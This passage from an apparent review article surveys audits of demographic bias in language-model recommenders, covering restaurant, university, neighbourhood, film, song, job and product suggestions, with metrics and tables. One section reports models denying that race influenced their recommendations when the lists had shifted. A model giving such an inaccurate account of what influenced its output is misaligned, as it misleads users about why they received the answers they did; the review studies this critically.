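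More direct evidence comes from a search system built on BERT. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, changed the names in otherwise identical professional profiles and measured how well each profile matched a query such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" In a small comparison, swapping one name for another moved the score by an average of 11.4%. Substituting invented strings moved it by 13.7%, and changing a number by only 1.5%. Much of the response to a name could therefore be a response to an unfamiliar string of letters.

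Kong used only five pairs of words for each type of change, so the similarity between names and invented strings is rough. Kong also measured the size of the shifts, whereas LMRec found shifts in a consistent direction. Random sensitivity to spelling would lower the prices of recommendations for some Black-associated names and raise them for others. To produce a gap in all seven cities, spelling or rarity would have to differ between the groups and be linked to price. That is possible, and LMRec didn't test invented or unusual white names to check it. Shen and colleagues also report their results by group, so it's unclear whether most of the Black-associated names shifted or a few shifted a lot.

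### Whether LMRec infers anything about the person

Even if race is behind the price gap, "inference" may be too strong a word for what LMRec does, because it could link Black-associated names to cheap restaurants without representing Black diners as a group. LMRec was trained to match text with restaurants, and reviewers of cheap restaurants might mention these names more often. Or BERT might already have linked the names, in its original training, to other words that are common in those reviews. Shen and colleagues doubt that names in the reviews are the only cause, because LMRec suggested level 4 restaurants for Black-associated names even in cities where they found no such names in reviews of those restaurants.

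If a system infers a user's race and responds to it, a name and a dialect that suggest the same race should have similar effects. LMRec's race test used only names, but Tonneau and colleagues compared different cues in a study of advice from three later models. When they used the same type of cue for Black and white users, the changes in the answers were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When they signalled the same race with different types of cue, the correlation was only 0.66. The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Names produced little or no average difference between Black and white users.

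The same study also has evidence that models respond to a guess about who the user is. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to guess the user's race from the prompt. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the guess helped predict the advice, and did so better than the race the researchers had meant to signal. But one model, OLMo-2, never guessed from African American English that a user was Black, and the dialect still changed its advice more than any other model's. It seems that a cue can affect advice through a guess about the person, the wording itself, or both.

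The results don't show which process was at work in LMRec, but a similar check would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train a simple program to predict race from the 768 numbers that BERT produces for some of the names, then test it on the other names. If the program succeeded, LMRec would have information about race available, though it might not use it.

### What the requests leave out

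LMRec had no user histories, and the requests didn't come from real diners, so Shen and colleagues couldn't check whether the recommendations were more accurate for one group than for another. Their scores show that the lists differ, but not who would have preferred which list.

As in any cold start, the system also had little information besides the cue. A user who asked for a vegan lunch with Jamal would probably see a smaller shift than one who asked only for a table with him, although the study included no requests like the first. Moradi and Farnadi, in *Tidying Up the Conversational Recommender Systems' Biases*, note that in a real conversation users can reject a suggestion and ask for something else. They expect this to correct some biases, but they think others, such as those of race and gender, could get worse as a system combines several biased components.

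## The view that some shifts are acceptable personalisation

A list of recommendations can change without getting worse. Shen and colleagues leave open whether suggesting desserts to women and pubs to men does any harm, and write that some unintended bias "may be allowable" if it is innocuous in a given setting. Earlier in the same article, they warn that these results "can be viewed as algorithm-enforced segregation". The right description depends partly on whether a cue such as a name should count as information about what someone wants.

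### The case for using context

People rarely spell out everything they want. Someone who asks for a restaurant "for me and my toddler" may also want high chairs and an early dinner. Linguists call the study of such unstated meaning *pragmatics*, and Kantharuban and colleagues apply it to chatbots. In their view, a request can convey both who the user is and whether the user wants that to influence the answer. For example, a Black student who mentions their race when asking about universities may want to hear about historically Black colleges.

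Kantharuban and colleagues found that when requests gave no hint of race, the suggestions closely resembled those for white users. Other users therefore had to reveal more about themselves than white users did to get suggestions that reflected their background. Deleting every cue would remove the stereotypes but leave everyone with a default that suits white users better.

Another argument for this view is that using gender can make recommendations more accurate on average. Suppose a city has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the women but only 40% of the men would rather go to a dessert place than a pub. A recommender that ignores gender and has to choose between the two will be right half the time. One that sends women to dessert places and men to pubs will be right 60% of the time.

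### The case against

In the same example, 40% of the women want a pub but are never suggested one. The two groups' tastes differ by 20 percentage points, yet their suggestions don't overlap at all. A list of 20 places can include both kinds, so the statistical argument supports at most a small difference between the groups' lists. Even that assumes the difference in taste is real, and a language model learns its associations from text that may exaggerate it.

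When the cue is only a hint, the recommender can also be wrong about the user's group. If it identified gender correctly 80% of the time, its success rate in the example would fall from 60% to 56%. Kantharuban and colleagues point out that people of any race may enjoy Japanese films or Mexican food, so treating these tastes as signs of race will produce wrong answers even when the aim is to personalise.

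A bad neighbourhood recommendation also does more harm than a bad dessert recommendation, because where someone lives affects years of their life. American cities have a history of redlining, which denied members of racial minorities housing and services outside certain areas. A chatbot that steers Black users towards Black neighbourhoods without being asked could reinforce that pattern, even if some of those users would have chosen the same places.

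Consent is also a problem, because a user who mentions volunteer work hasn't agreed to its use as evidence of race and usually can't tell that it had any effect. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* describes users as unable to see, contest or opt out of this influence. In that study, even telling a model to ignore demographics occasionally increased stereotyping. Kantharuban and colleagues raise a similar concern about chatbots that remember earlier conversations. When they wrote, OpenAI's memory feature was on by default, and users had to look through the stored memories to find out what it had saved about them.

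Venkateswaran and colleagues argue that using customers' age or gender to tailor recommendations without their consent may narrow their choices to niche suggestions they don't want, and may reduce businesses' sales.

### The argument from autonomy

Some of these objections are about freedom rather than accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) distinguish *descriptive autonomy*, which is what a person needs to act autonomously, from *normative autonomy*, which is the right to be treated as someone who can make their own decisions. A misleading advertisement that fools nobody violates normative autonomy but not descriptive autonomy.

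Philosophers disagree about what descriptive autonomy requires. On internalist accounts, people act autonomously when they act on motives they recognise as their own. On externalist accounts, they must respond to good reasons and reflect on what they are doing. Bonicalzi and colleagues don't choose between these accounts, but describe three ways recommenders may undermine autonomy: by manipulating or deceiving users, by reshaping their sense of identity, and by limiting their knowledge and critical thinking.

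The concern about identity is the closest to the dispute over stereotypes. Recommenders sort people into broad categories that those people may not care about, then adjust to their responses. Someone who is recommended mostly one genre of music will play some of it, be recommended more of it, and perhaps come to think of themselves as a fan. The system can thus help make a stereotype more accurate.

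Bonicalzi and colleagues also accept that recommendations can support autonomy. Good suggestions help people act on their own tastes and spare them sorting through thousands of options. Outside influences shape everyone's tastes anyway, and a recommender's picture of what people like may sometimes be more accurate than their own.

Bonicalzi and colleagues' argument is narrower than it appears in Venkateswaran and colleagues' summary, which describes recommenders as interfering with autonomy when they rely on latent information rather than explicit queries. Bonicalzi and colleagues write that unrequested suggestions, even persuasive ones, are not enough to threaten autonomy. They worry about systems that override what people want, or that influence them in hidden ways and so prevent an informed choice. Their point about identity also depends on repeated use, whereas most of the studies of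 cues look at a single request. The autonomy objection to a single list of recommendations is therefore mainly about concealment.

As remedies, they suggest asking users which categories matter to them and showing more clearly how the system uses categories. But they warn that an explanation written to be easy to understand may be false.

### What seven chat models recommended to four racial groups

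Kantharuban and colleagues published their study in *Findings of ACL 2025*, a volume of computational linguistics papers. They collected the data in February 2025 from GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. The simulated users were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans who asked the models to recommend five American universities, or five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Each of the seven models answered 8,600 requests per task, for a total of about 120,000.

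The requests included ordinary details, such as test scores or a monthly budget. Some contained no cue about race. Others used features of a dialect, mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as a sport or hobby, or stated the user's race after "Keep in mind that I am". The researchers chose the associated sports, hobbies and other details by asking the models for the most stereotypical examples for each group and removing any that came up for several groups. These details are therefore unusually strong cues, and real users' hobbies would probably have less effect.

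For each list, the researchers used government statistics to calculate the average share of people in the recommended places who were of the user's race. For a list $R$ and a group $g$, this is

$$\text{mean share}(R, g) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \frac{\text{number of people of group } g \text{ in } r}{\text{number of people in } r}$$

The paper reports that identity had a statistically significant influence (p < 0.001), but with 120,000 requests even a trivial difference could be significant, so the sizes of the differences are more informative. The table averages the university results over all seven models and the neighbourhood results over six. It leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet's neighbourhood results because the paper repeats some of that model's university figures in their place.

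| Task and user's race | No cue | Dialect | Associated detail | Race stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, white | 79.7% | 79.2% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| Universities, Black | 9.0% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Universities, Hispanic | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 32.4% |
| Universities, Asian | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| Neighbourhoods, white | 45.0% | 43.0% | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| Neighbourhoods, Black | 10.4% | 11.0% | 21.0% | 37.0% |
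| Neighbourhoods, Hispanic | 30.1% | 32.0% | 39.9% | 46.6% |
| Neighbourhoods, Asian | 11.9% | 11.5% | 16.1% | 18.5% |

For users who weren't white, stating their race had by far the largest effect, which is desirable if the statement is a request for personalisation. Dialect had little effect. Associated details changed the university lists slightly but doubled the Black share of the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users. In a list of five neighbourhoods, replacing one that is 10% Black with one that is 70% Black raises the list's average Black share by 12 points. The associated details had slightly less effect than one such swap, and stating the user's race had slightly more effect than two.

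The neighbourhood result is hard to interpret because the models were probably responding to more than race. White users who mentioned details associated with being white got whiter neighbourhoods than those who said outright that they were white. Some of those details, such as a hobby, can be good reasons to prefer one area over another. An optional sentence in the requests said that the user "really" wanted to live near a certain amenity. If the researchers chose amenities associated with a racial group, part of the shift was a response to a stated preference.

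Kantharuban and colleagues also looked for stereotypes in the models' explanations by ranking the words most associated with each group. When dialect was the only cue, "lenient" ranked high for Hispanic students and "work" for Black students. When users stated their race, "stem-focused" ranked high for Asian students and "agricultural" for Black students. This evidence is weaker than the shares because some words will rank high in any such list, and these lists also include common words such as "little", "even" and "take". "Agricultural" may come from the name of North Carolina Agricultural and Technical State University, a historically Black university in Greensboro, since "greensboro" is on the same list.

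The study also measured how varied the recommended neighbourhoods were for users who stated their race, on a scale where 1 means that a model recommended every neighbourhood equally often. GPT-4o scored 0.49 for Black users and 0.55 for white users. The neighbourhoods where these groups actually live scored 0.77 and 0.87, so GPT-4o's lists were narrow for both groups. Llama 3.1 70B's lists were much narrower, scoring 0.11 for Black users and 0.22 for white users. The neighbourhoods it recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. Because these figures cover only users who stated their race, they don't show whether stating it made the lists narrower.

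### Whether the models disclosed the influence

After each list, the researchers asked in the same conversation, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" and required a yes or no. When the request had only implied the user's race, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. When users had stated their race, the models usually answered yes, but rarely did so for white users.

To check the answers, Kantharuban and colleagues compared the recommendations they referred to with recommendations from requests that gave no hint of race. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended to Black users were 35.6% Black on average when it answered yes and 15.9% when it answered no, compared with 12.5% for requests with no racial cue. The shift was larger when the model answered yes, but it was still present when the model answered no. The other models showed the same pattern for nearly every group except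 white users. The gap between lists with a "no" answer and lists with no cue was often small, though. In the university lists for Black users, it was under two percentage points for every model and practically zero for GPT-4o Mini (11.18% against 11.17%).

These averages can't show that any particular "no" was false. Many of the requests behind those answers probably contained only dialect features, which barely changed the lists. It is also a strange question for users to ask if they have never mentioned their race.

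Still, asking a chat model whether a cue influenced its recommendations is a poor check, because the model answers from the text of the conversation, which contains no record of what influenced the list. A more reliable check would be to run the request again without the cue and compare the results, allowing for the changes that any rewording causes. A service could do this for the user and show both lists.

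Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that models should take a user's identity into account only when the user wants them to, and should disclose it whenever they do. They explicitly reject the idea that personalisation justifies bias.

### What would separate personalisation from stereotyping

Disclosure alone can't settle the dispute, because people might welcome a hidden shift or resent one they know about. The most direct test would be to show people the shifted and unshifted lists, unlabelled, and ask them to choose. None of the studies described so far did this. Kantharuban and colleagues used simulated users, and their measure doesn't show whether Black users want to live in neighbourhoods with more Black residents.

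Gan and Dong come closer, because they used real people's film ratings and listening records. They found that adding a sentence with the user's gender or age moved the recommendations towards items popular in that group. They then reordered the results to favour items less typical of the group, and checked both versions against the items users later liked. Reordering raised the share of users with at least one of these liked items in their top 20 from 84.2% to 88.5%, averaged over models and datasets. It slightly lowered a measure that gives more credit to liked items near the top, from 0.496 to 0.487.

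Moving away from the stereotype therefore did little harm to accuracy and may have improved it. But this result comes from comparing lists before and after reordering, not lists with and without the cue. The records may also reflect what earlier recommenders suggested, the feedback loop that Bonicalzi and colleagues describe.

Another test is whether one group gets cheaper or worse suggestions. In the restaurant study, the recommendations included more cheap places for Black-associated names. This is harder to defend as a matter of taste than the differences in desserts and pubs, since nobody had mentioned a budget. There is less evidence on quality. Kantharuban and colleagues measured who lives or studies in the recommended places, but not the places' rents or graduation rates.

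The recommended neighbourhoods were also compared with where each group lives, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Llama 3.1 405B's recommendations matched less closely for Black users than for white users, at 0.82 against 0.63. In the other six models the gap was at most 0.06, and in two of them the match was closer for Black users. A close match may not be desirable, because a list that reflects where people live now would also reflect segregation.

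It would also help to know whether a shift persists once users say what they want. Some shifts remain even when the prompt gives a fair amount of information about the user. The neighbourhood requests included a budget and a means of transport, and Gan and Dong's prompts included 25 films or songs from the user's history. But neither study had users state a preference that contradicted the stereotype, such as a woman asking for a pub.

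The nearest evidence concerns users who state their identity. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who said they belonged to one group and then discussed interests stereotypically linked to another, such as a man who likes clothing design. In three small models, they used simple programs called *probes* to predict the user's group from the model's internal numbers. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for some groups, including users who said they were white.

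The effect on the models' answers was smaller. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked the models for stories, advice and other responses that should reflect the user's background, and counted which groups the answers mentioned. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Stating one's identity therefore often helps but doesn't always override a stereotype. Stating a preference might work better, because it directly specifies what to recommend.

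## Whether the shifts appear in chat models told or hinted who the user is

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, at least three groups of researchers had tested whether its recommendations changed with who the user seemed to be. The models are long out of date, but later audits still use the researchers' methods.

Because chat models usually reply without scores, the researchers had to compare the lists themselves.

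### Measuring how far a list moves

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, introduced a method that several later audits adopted. (Their lead author is not the Zhang of the 2021 film study.) They sent the model a *neutral request*, which says nothing about the user's group, and then the same request with a group added. The overlap between the neutral list $N$ and the group's list $G$ is the number of items in both, divided by the number of different items in the two lists together:

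$$J(N, G) = \frac{|N \cap G|}{|N \cup G|}$$

Here is an invented example with lists of five films.

| Request | Films | Shared with neutral list | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | *Alien*, *Heat*, *Jaws*, *Rocky*, *Up* | | |
| From a woman | *Alien*, *Jaws*, *Up*, *Carol*, *Emma* | 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| From a man | *Alien*, *Heat*, *Jaws*, *Rocky*, *Drive* | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The gap between the two groups is 0.24. With more than two groups, Zhang, Bao and colleagues subtract the lowest overlap from the highest and treat a larger gap as less fair.

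The gap can be zero even when the recommendations follow a stereotype. Suppose the man's list were *Alien*, *Jaws*, *Rocky*, *Drive* and *Speed*. It would share three films with the neutral list, as the woman's does, so the gap would be zero even though she gets two romances and he gets two car-chase films. Comparing the man's list directly with the woman's would show the difference, because they share only two films, an overlap of 2/8.

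It is also unclear whether the group whose list is furthest from the neutral one is worse off. Zhang, Bao and colleagues call this group "disadvantaged", but a model's default list may suit one group better than others, as the 2025 study of universities and neighbourhoods found for white users. The measure shows how much a group's list differs from the neutral one, but not whether its members would like their list.

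### ChatGPT's songs and films

Each request was for 20 song or film titles. The neutral version began "I am a fan of [names]", and in the other versions the researchers added a word or phrase such as "African" or "female" before "fan". They used 500 popular singers and 500 film directors, and tested eight attributes: age, gender, race, religion, country, continent, occupation and physical traits. The table shows the overlaps for five of these.

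| Attribute | Songs: closest and furthest group | Gap | Films: closest and furthest group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.792 and 0.745 | 0.048 | 0.573 and 0.380 | 0.193 |
| Race | 0.754 and 0.737 | 0.017 | 0.491 and 0.325 | 0.166 |
| Gender | 0.780 and 0.762 | 0.018 | 0.545 and 0.459 | 0.087 |
| Religion | 0.706 and 0.650 | 0.055 | 0.406 and 0.341 | 0.065 |
| Age | 0.788 and 0.774 | 0.014 | 0.541 and 0.512 | 0.029 |

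An overlap of 0.491 means that about 13 of the 20 films matched the neutral list, and 0.325 means about 10. The racial group closest to the neutral list therefore shared roughly three more films with it than the furthest group did. For songs, the difference between genders was about a fifth of one song.

The gap also makes religion look fairer than gender, even though mentioning any religion replaced more than eight of the 20 films and mentioning either gender replaced between six and seven and a half. This happens because the religions all changed the list by similar amounts.

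Some of the change in recommendations probably has nothing to do with groups. Even the attributes with the least effect replaced about two songs or five films, which suggests that adding almost any word to the request changes the list somewhat. This is a good reason to look at gaps between groups instead of the raw distance from the neutral list.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues also used two measures that account for list order, one of which gives more weight to shared items near the top. Its reported scores for songs are about 0.25, which the formula as printed can't produce when about 17 of 20 songs match, so the simple overlap is safer to rely on.

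The differences between continents persisted when the researchers misspelled the continents, writing "Afrian" or "Amerian", and when they asked in Chinese. The film lists from the Chinese prompts overlapped much less with each other because ChatGPT mixed Chinese and English titles at random, and a program that compares titles counts the same film in two languages as two films.

### How much a list changes by itself

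Chat models normally pick each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called *temperature*. Two identical requests can therefore produce different lists, and auditors need to know how much those lists differ.

Suppose the researcher in the invented example sends the neutral request many times, and the resulting lists overlap by 0.67 on average. The man's list then differs from the neutral list no more than neutral lists differ from each other, and only the woman's list has shifted. If the neutral lists overlap by only 0.43, neither result is evidence of a shift.

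Zhang, Bao and colleagues avoided most of this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. They did not compare repeated runs, though, and answers can still vary at temperature zero. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models configured to be deterministic.

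Even a repeatable list can change when the request is worded slightly differently. If two titles are almost equally probable, an extra word can change which one the model picks, and every later title may then change too. OpenAI researchers give an example of this sensitivity to wording in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). A user asked ChatGPT for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on the user's name, but the difference between names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

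Chance differences of this kind should mostly cancel out when averaged over many requests. Suppose the overlaps for individual artists have a standard deviation of 0.2, a plausible but invented figure. With 500 artists, the gap between two groups would then have a standard error of about 0.013. The gap of 0.166 between races for films would be far too large to be due to chance, but the gap of 0.018 between genders for songs could easily be. Chance also widens the gap between the highest and lowest groups when there are more groups, which makes attributes with many values, such as country, look less fair.

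Researchers have dealt with the randomness in several ways:

- *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) uses the same random draws for the neutral request and the request that names a group. This removes some of the noise, though the draws can still lead to different words once the probabilities differ.
- The pain management audit also matches the random draws, and reports a *noise floor*, meaning how much the answers change when nothing in the prompt does. It uses two names per group, so that one odd name is less likely to look like a group effect. It also cites a study of a clinical AI agent that changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, and in 17.9% of pairs when the decision was about caution with controlled substances.
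- Eloundou and colleagues subtract stereotypes that run in the opposite direction, as described below.

None of these steps accounts for the effect of adding a word. An audit would need a control for that, such as "I am a left-handed fan of", which adds a detail about the user that should make no difference. The reworded instructions that Gan and Dong tested are close to such a control.

### Job suggestions for a laid-off friend

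In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked for job suggestions for a friend who had just been laid off. The friend would have to return to a named country if unable to find work, and wanted to know what jobs to look into while still in the United States. The prompt thus implied the friend's nationality and indicated gender with a pronoun.

The researchers used 19 countries and three wordings of the prompt, and collected 50 answers for each combination. They had asked ChatGPT for a list of common nationalities, and it named no African ones. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model ChatGPT used at the time, and the largest version of Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA's lack of chat training showed in its answers, which contained 6,106 different job titles, including "Bed Warmer" and "Arabian Princess", compared with 614 from ChatGPT.

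Both models suggested assistant and administrative jobs more often for women, and trades such as plumbing and welding more often for men. In two of the three wordings, ChatGPT suggested driving, warehouse and labouring jobs over 20 percentage points more often to men than to women. LLaMA's largest difference between genders was under 10 points.

Chance is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's gap, because each wording of the prompt had about 1,000 answers per gender. With that many answers, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points. The probability that ChatGPT would suggest a given type of job also varied somewhat across the three wordings, with an average standard deviation of 7.6 points.

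The differences by nationality were larger. In two of the wordings, ChatGPT suggested engineering and software jobs in over 90% of its answers for every nationality except Mexican. For Mexicans, it did so in less than 15% of answers in all three wordings. The researchers also asked the models for the average pay of each job, and ChatGPT's median figures show the same split between Mexicans and the other nationalities.

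| Country the friend might return to | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | $30,000 | $29,000 |
| None mentioned | $33,000 | $45,000 |
| India | $88,000 | $93,000 |
| Germany | $92,000 | $98,000 |
| Switzerland | $106,000 | $105,000 |

LLaMA also gave Mexicans the lowest median pay, $45,000 for men and $43,000 for women, but its medians for the other countries were closer, at $50,000 to $80,000.

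Salinas and colleagues had expected the request that named no country to give roughly the average of the others, but it was an outlier. They point out that it differed from the other requests by several words, whereas those differed from one another only in the country. The neutral request also didn't mention that the user might have to leave the United States. Someone who must leave if they don't have a job may well hold a work visa, and many such visas go to skilled professionals. ChatGPT may therefore have treated these users as skilled professionals and suggested professional jobs. If so, it did this for every nationality tested except Mexican.

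This is a problem for any measure based on a neutral list. The recommendations for the Mexican friend were the closest to neutral in pay, so a measure like the one for songs and films could have ranked Mexicans as the best-treated group. Comparing the nationalities with one another avoids this mistake.

Salinas and colleagues also compared the suggestions with US labour statistics for 2021. ChatGPT often suggested a job more to men if more men held that job. But its pay estimates were almost equal for men and women, which understated the real pay gap.

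### Names in place of labels

Few people state their race in a request, but many services have their users' names. In *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave several versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2 a user's name and browsing history, and asked them to rank news articles or job adverts. The names came from lists of popular first names in 229 countries and regions, and the histories from real users of a Microsoft news service and the job site CareerBuilder.

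The models recommended more political news for men's names and more health, art and sport news for women's. They also recommended more service jobs for men's names and more medical jobs for women's. Black-associated names got more political news and less art news, and more service jobs and fewer education jobs. University email addresses from different continents produced patterns similar to those for names.

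These patterns may not be stable. The researchers also simulated a series of requests in which the user always opened the top article, adding it to the browsing history. Over time, the models recommended more art news to users with men's names than to those with women's names, the reverse of the result for single requests.

The data recorded what people had clicked on or applied for, so Xu, Wang and colleagues could also compare the quality of the rankings. They scored each group by how near the top the model placed the item the person had chosen, then calculated how far each group's score was from the average across groups. For example, if the score were 0.60 for men's names and 0.56 for women's, each group would be 0.02 from the average of 0.58. This comes closer to measuring harm than overlap does, because it shows whether one group's recommendations are less useful.

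By this measure, names produced differences two to four times as large as those from explicit labels such as "male" or "white". For continents, names and labels had similar effects. The sizes of the differences are hard to interpret because some reported figures reach 0.8. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, the average distance between the groups and their mean can't exceed 0.5. The ratios may still be right if the same scaling applies to names and labels.

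Xu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models infer a user's group from the name, based on a program they trained to predict the group from the recommended items. For ChatGPT's news rankings, the program identified gender 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and race 66% of the time, compared with 33%. For job rankings, it identified gender only 55% of the time. These results show that the lists differed between groups, but this could happen without the models inferring anything about the person. A rare name might also change the ranking because it is unfamiliar, as Kong's invented strings did in a search system.

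Eloundou and colleagues studied names on a much larger scale, using millions of real ChatGPT conversations and six OpenAI models. They took the opening messages and generated new answers as if the chatbot had stored a different name for the user. Another language model then judged whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype.

To allow for randomness, they counted stereotypes in both directions and subtracted one rate from the other. If Mary is advised to become a nurse and John a doctor in 5% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 4%, the net rate is 1%. If the names had no effect, the net rate would be about zero.

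Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but the rate was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2%, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of the answers. Ratings for race were generally lower than for gender, except for restaurant recommendations, because the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The judging model agreed less with human raters about race than about gender, so the low ratings for race are less certain.

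These rates are not directly comparable with the results of the earlier audits. Eloundou and colleagues counted only differences that the judge considered harmful, whereas an overlap score counts every changed title. Many real requests, such as those to correct code, also leave little room for a name to affect the response. The average over all conversations can therefore be low even if restaurant lists shift noticeably.

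The researchers also tested versions of the models from before *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. Across the four models and the tasks they compared, the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times as large before this stage as after it. This is evidence that training for chat reduced the kind of stereotype they measured. Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because the conversations are private.

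### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The ChatGPT audit of songs and films was not a true cold start, because naming a favourite singer or director gives the model a strong hint about taste. Andre, Roy and colleagues made this point in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* and removed the hint. They gave each model a catalogue of 500 films, songs or colleges and asked it to choose 20 for a user, providing either one attribute of that user or none. They tested Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

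How far a model's lists shifted had no steady relation to its size. For songs and films, the middle-sized Gemma's lists shifted least and the smallest's shifted most, but the smallest did comparatively well on colleges. Andre and colleagues think the small and large models' lists shifted for different reasons. The smallest had trouble following the instructions and sometimes strayed from the catalogue, while the largest followed them well and may have given the user's attribute too much weight.

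A high score can thus reflect poor answers as well as bias. For songs, Llama's lists had an average overlap of 0.54 with its neutral lists, compared with 0.73 for the middle-sized Gemma. The researchers read Llama's answers and found that it sometimes repeated a song several times, which probably made it look more biased than it was. They averaged every result over five runs with different random draws and used the spread between runs as error bars. The error bars show how precise the scores are, but the overlap between two neutral lists from different runs would be a more useful baseline.

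The type of film is more revealing than the overlap. The table shows how many action films the middle-sized Gemma recommended.

| User described as | Share of action films | Number in a list of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "a boy" | 40.5% | 8.1 |
| No description | 35.0% | 7.0 |
| "a male" | 32.0% | 6.4 |
| "a female" | 18.0% | 3.6 |
| "a girl" | 14.8% | 3.0 |

Both words for female users roughly halved the number of action films, while the words for male users hardly changed it, so the default list was close to the list for men. A count of shared titles can't provide this kind of result.

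Andre and colleagues also checked where the recommended films came from. When the largest Gemma model had no description of the user, 91.3% of its recommendations were Western, close to the share for an American (94.0%) and far above the shares for a Chinese user (48.0%) or a Japanese user (22.0%). The catalogue of highly rated films may have been mostly Western, so the 91.3% is hard to judge alone. For "an African", the share was 96.0%, higher than for an American. The researchers call this result anomalous, and it shows that a model's errors don't always follow the expected stereotype.

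In a further test, they described the user as a fan of action films. The lists then shifted less for many attributes, and the reduction was especially clear for "a girl". This suggests that a stated preference can outweigh a stereotype. But part of the reduction may be automatic. If the model picks mostly from the action films in the catalogue, it has fewer titles to choose from, so any two lists will overlap more.

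In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, and collected 15 answers per combination. Words such as "hair", "oil" and "beard" were typical of the lists for Black people, "facial", "tea" and "rice" of those for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" of those for white people. No words stood out for Latino people or for women.

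Even with race-related words removed, a simple program could tell the lists for other racial groups from those for white people with 98% accuracy. For gender, the accuracy was 70%. This test accounts for randomness in the answers, because the program could not do so well if repeated answers for one group varied as much as answers for different groups. But the program also used GPT-4o's explanations, which may have been easier to tell apart than the products.

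These results are weak evidence of unintended bias because the prompt named the group and required GPT-4o to explain why its members "would need or benefit from" each product. A model that ignored the group would have failed to follow the instructions. The study shows which products GPT-4o associated with each group, but not whether it would have used those associations without being told to.

*Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026) repeated the song and film audit with Google's Gemini, using lists of 25. The gaps between groups remained, and the four least fair attributes were the same as for ChatGPT, in the same order: religion, continent, occupation and country for songs, and race, country, continent and religion for films. The match could come from similar training text or from the method, since both audits used the same attributes and some attributes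 have more groups to compare than others.

The broadest of the 2026 audits, *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026), compares groups with each other instead of with a neutral user. The researchers gave six models a list of up to 20 films, books or games that a real person had liked, added a sentence such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man", and asked for ten recommendations. All six models had downloadable weights and at most 34 billion parameters, and the researchers leave the leading closed models to future work.

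They scored the difference between each pair of lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), giving more weight to items near the top. The average differences across the six models were large.

| | Woman or man | Twenties or fifties | White or Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Books | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Games | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Race had the largest effect for films and books but the smallest for games. The effect also varied widely between models. Changing the user's race moved one Qwen model's game recommendations by only 0.07, but it moved a Mistral model's film recommendations by 0.98, which means the two sets of films had almost nothing in common.

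Lu and colleagues used temperature zero, so random choice of words doesn't explain these shifts, but sensitivity to the prompt's wording might. The 0.45 for gender and films is within the range that Gan and Dong found when they reworded their instructions, although they used different models and prompts. The larger figures for race are harder to explain this way, but these scores don't show whether Black users got a particular kind of film or just a different selection.

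Lu and colleagues also measured how much the sentence about gender, age or race changed a model's internal numbers, which bears on whether the shifts come from an inference about the user. The size of this change was only weakly related to how much the recommendations changed. In some cases the list changed completely while the internal numbers barely changed.

They then edited the internal numbers of two Qwen models to suppress the pattern that distinguished women from men. If that pattern caused the shift, the lists for women and men should have become more alike. For films, the internal difference between women and men shrank nearly eightfold in the larger model, but the difference between its lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76. This counts against the simple explanation that the model stores the user's gender in one place and picks films accordingly. However, the editing might also have made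 the model's choices more erratic in general. Suppressing an unrelated pattern of similar size would help check this.

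## Whether dialect alone changes what a model suggests

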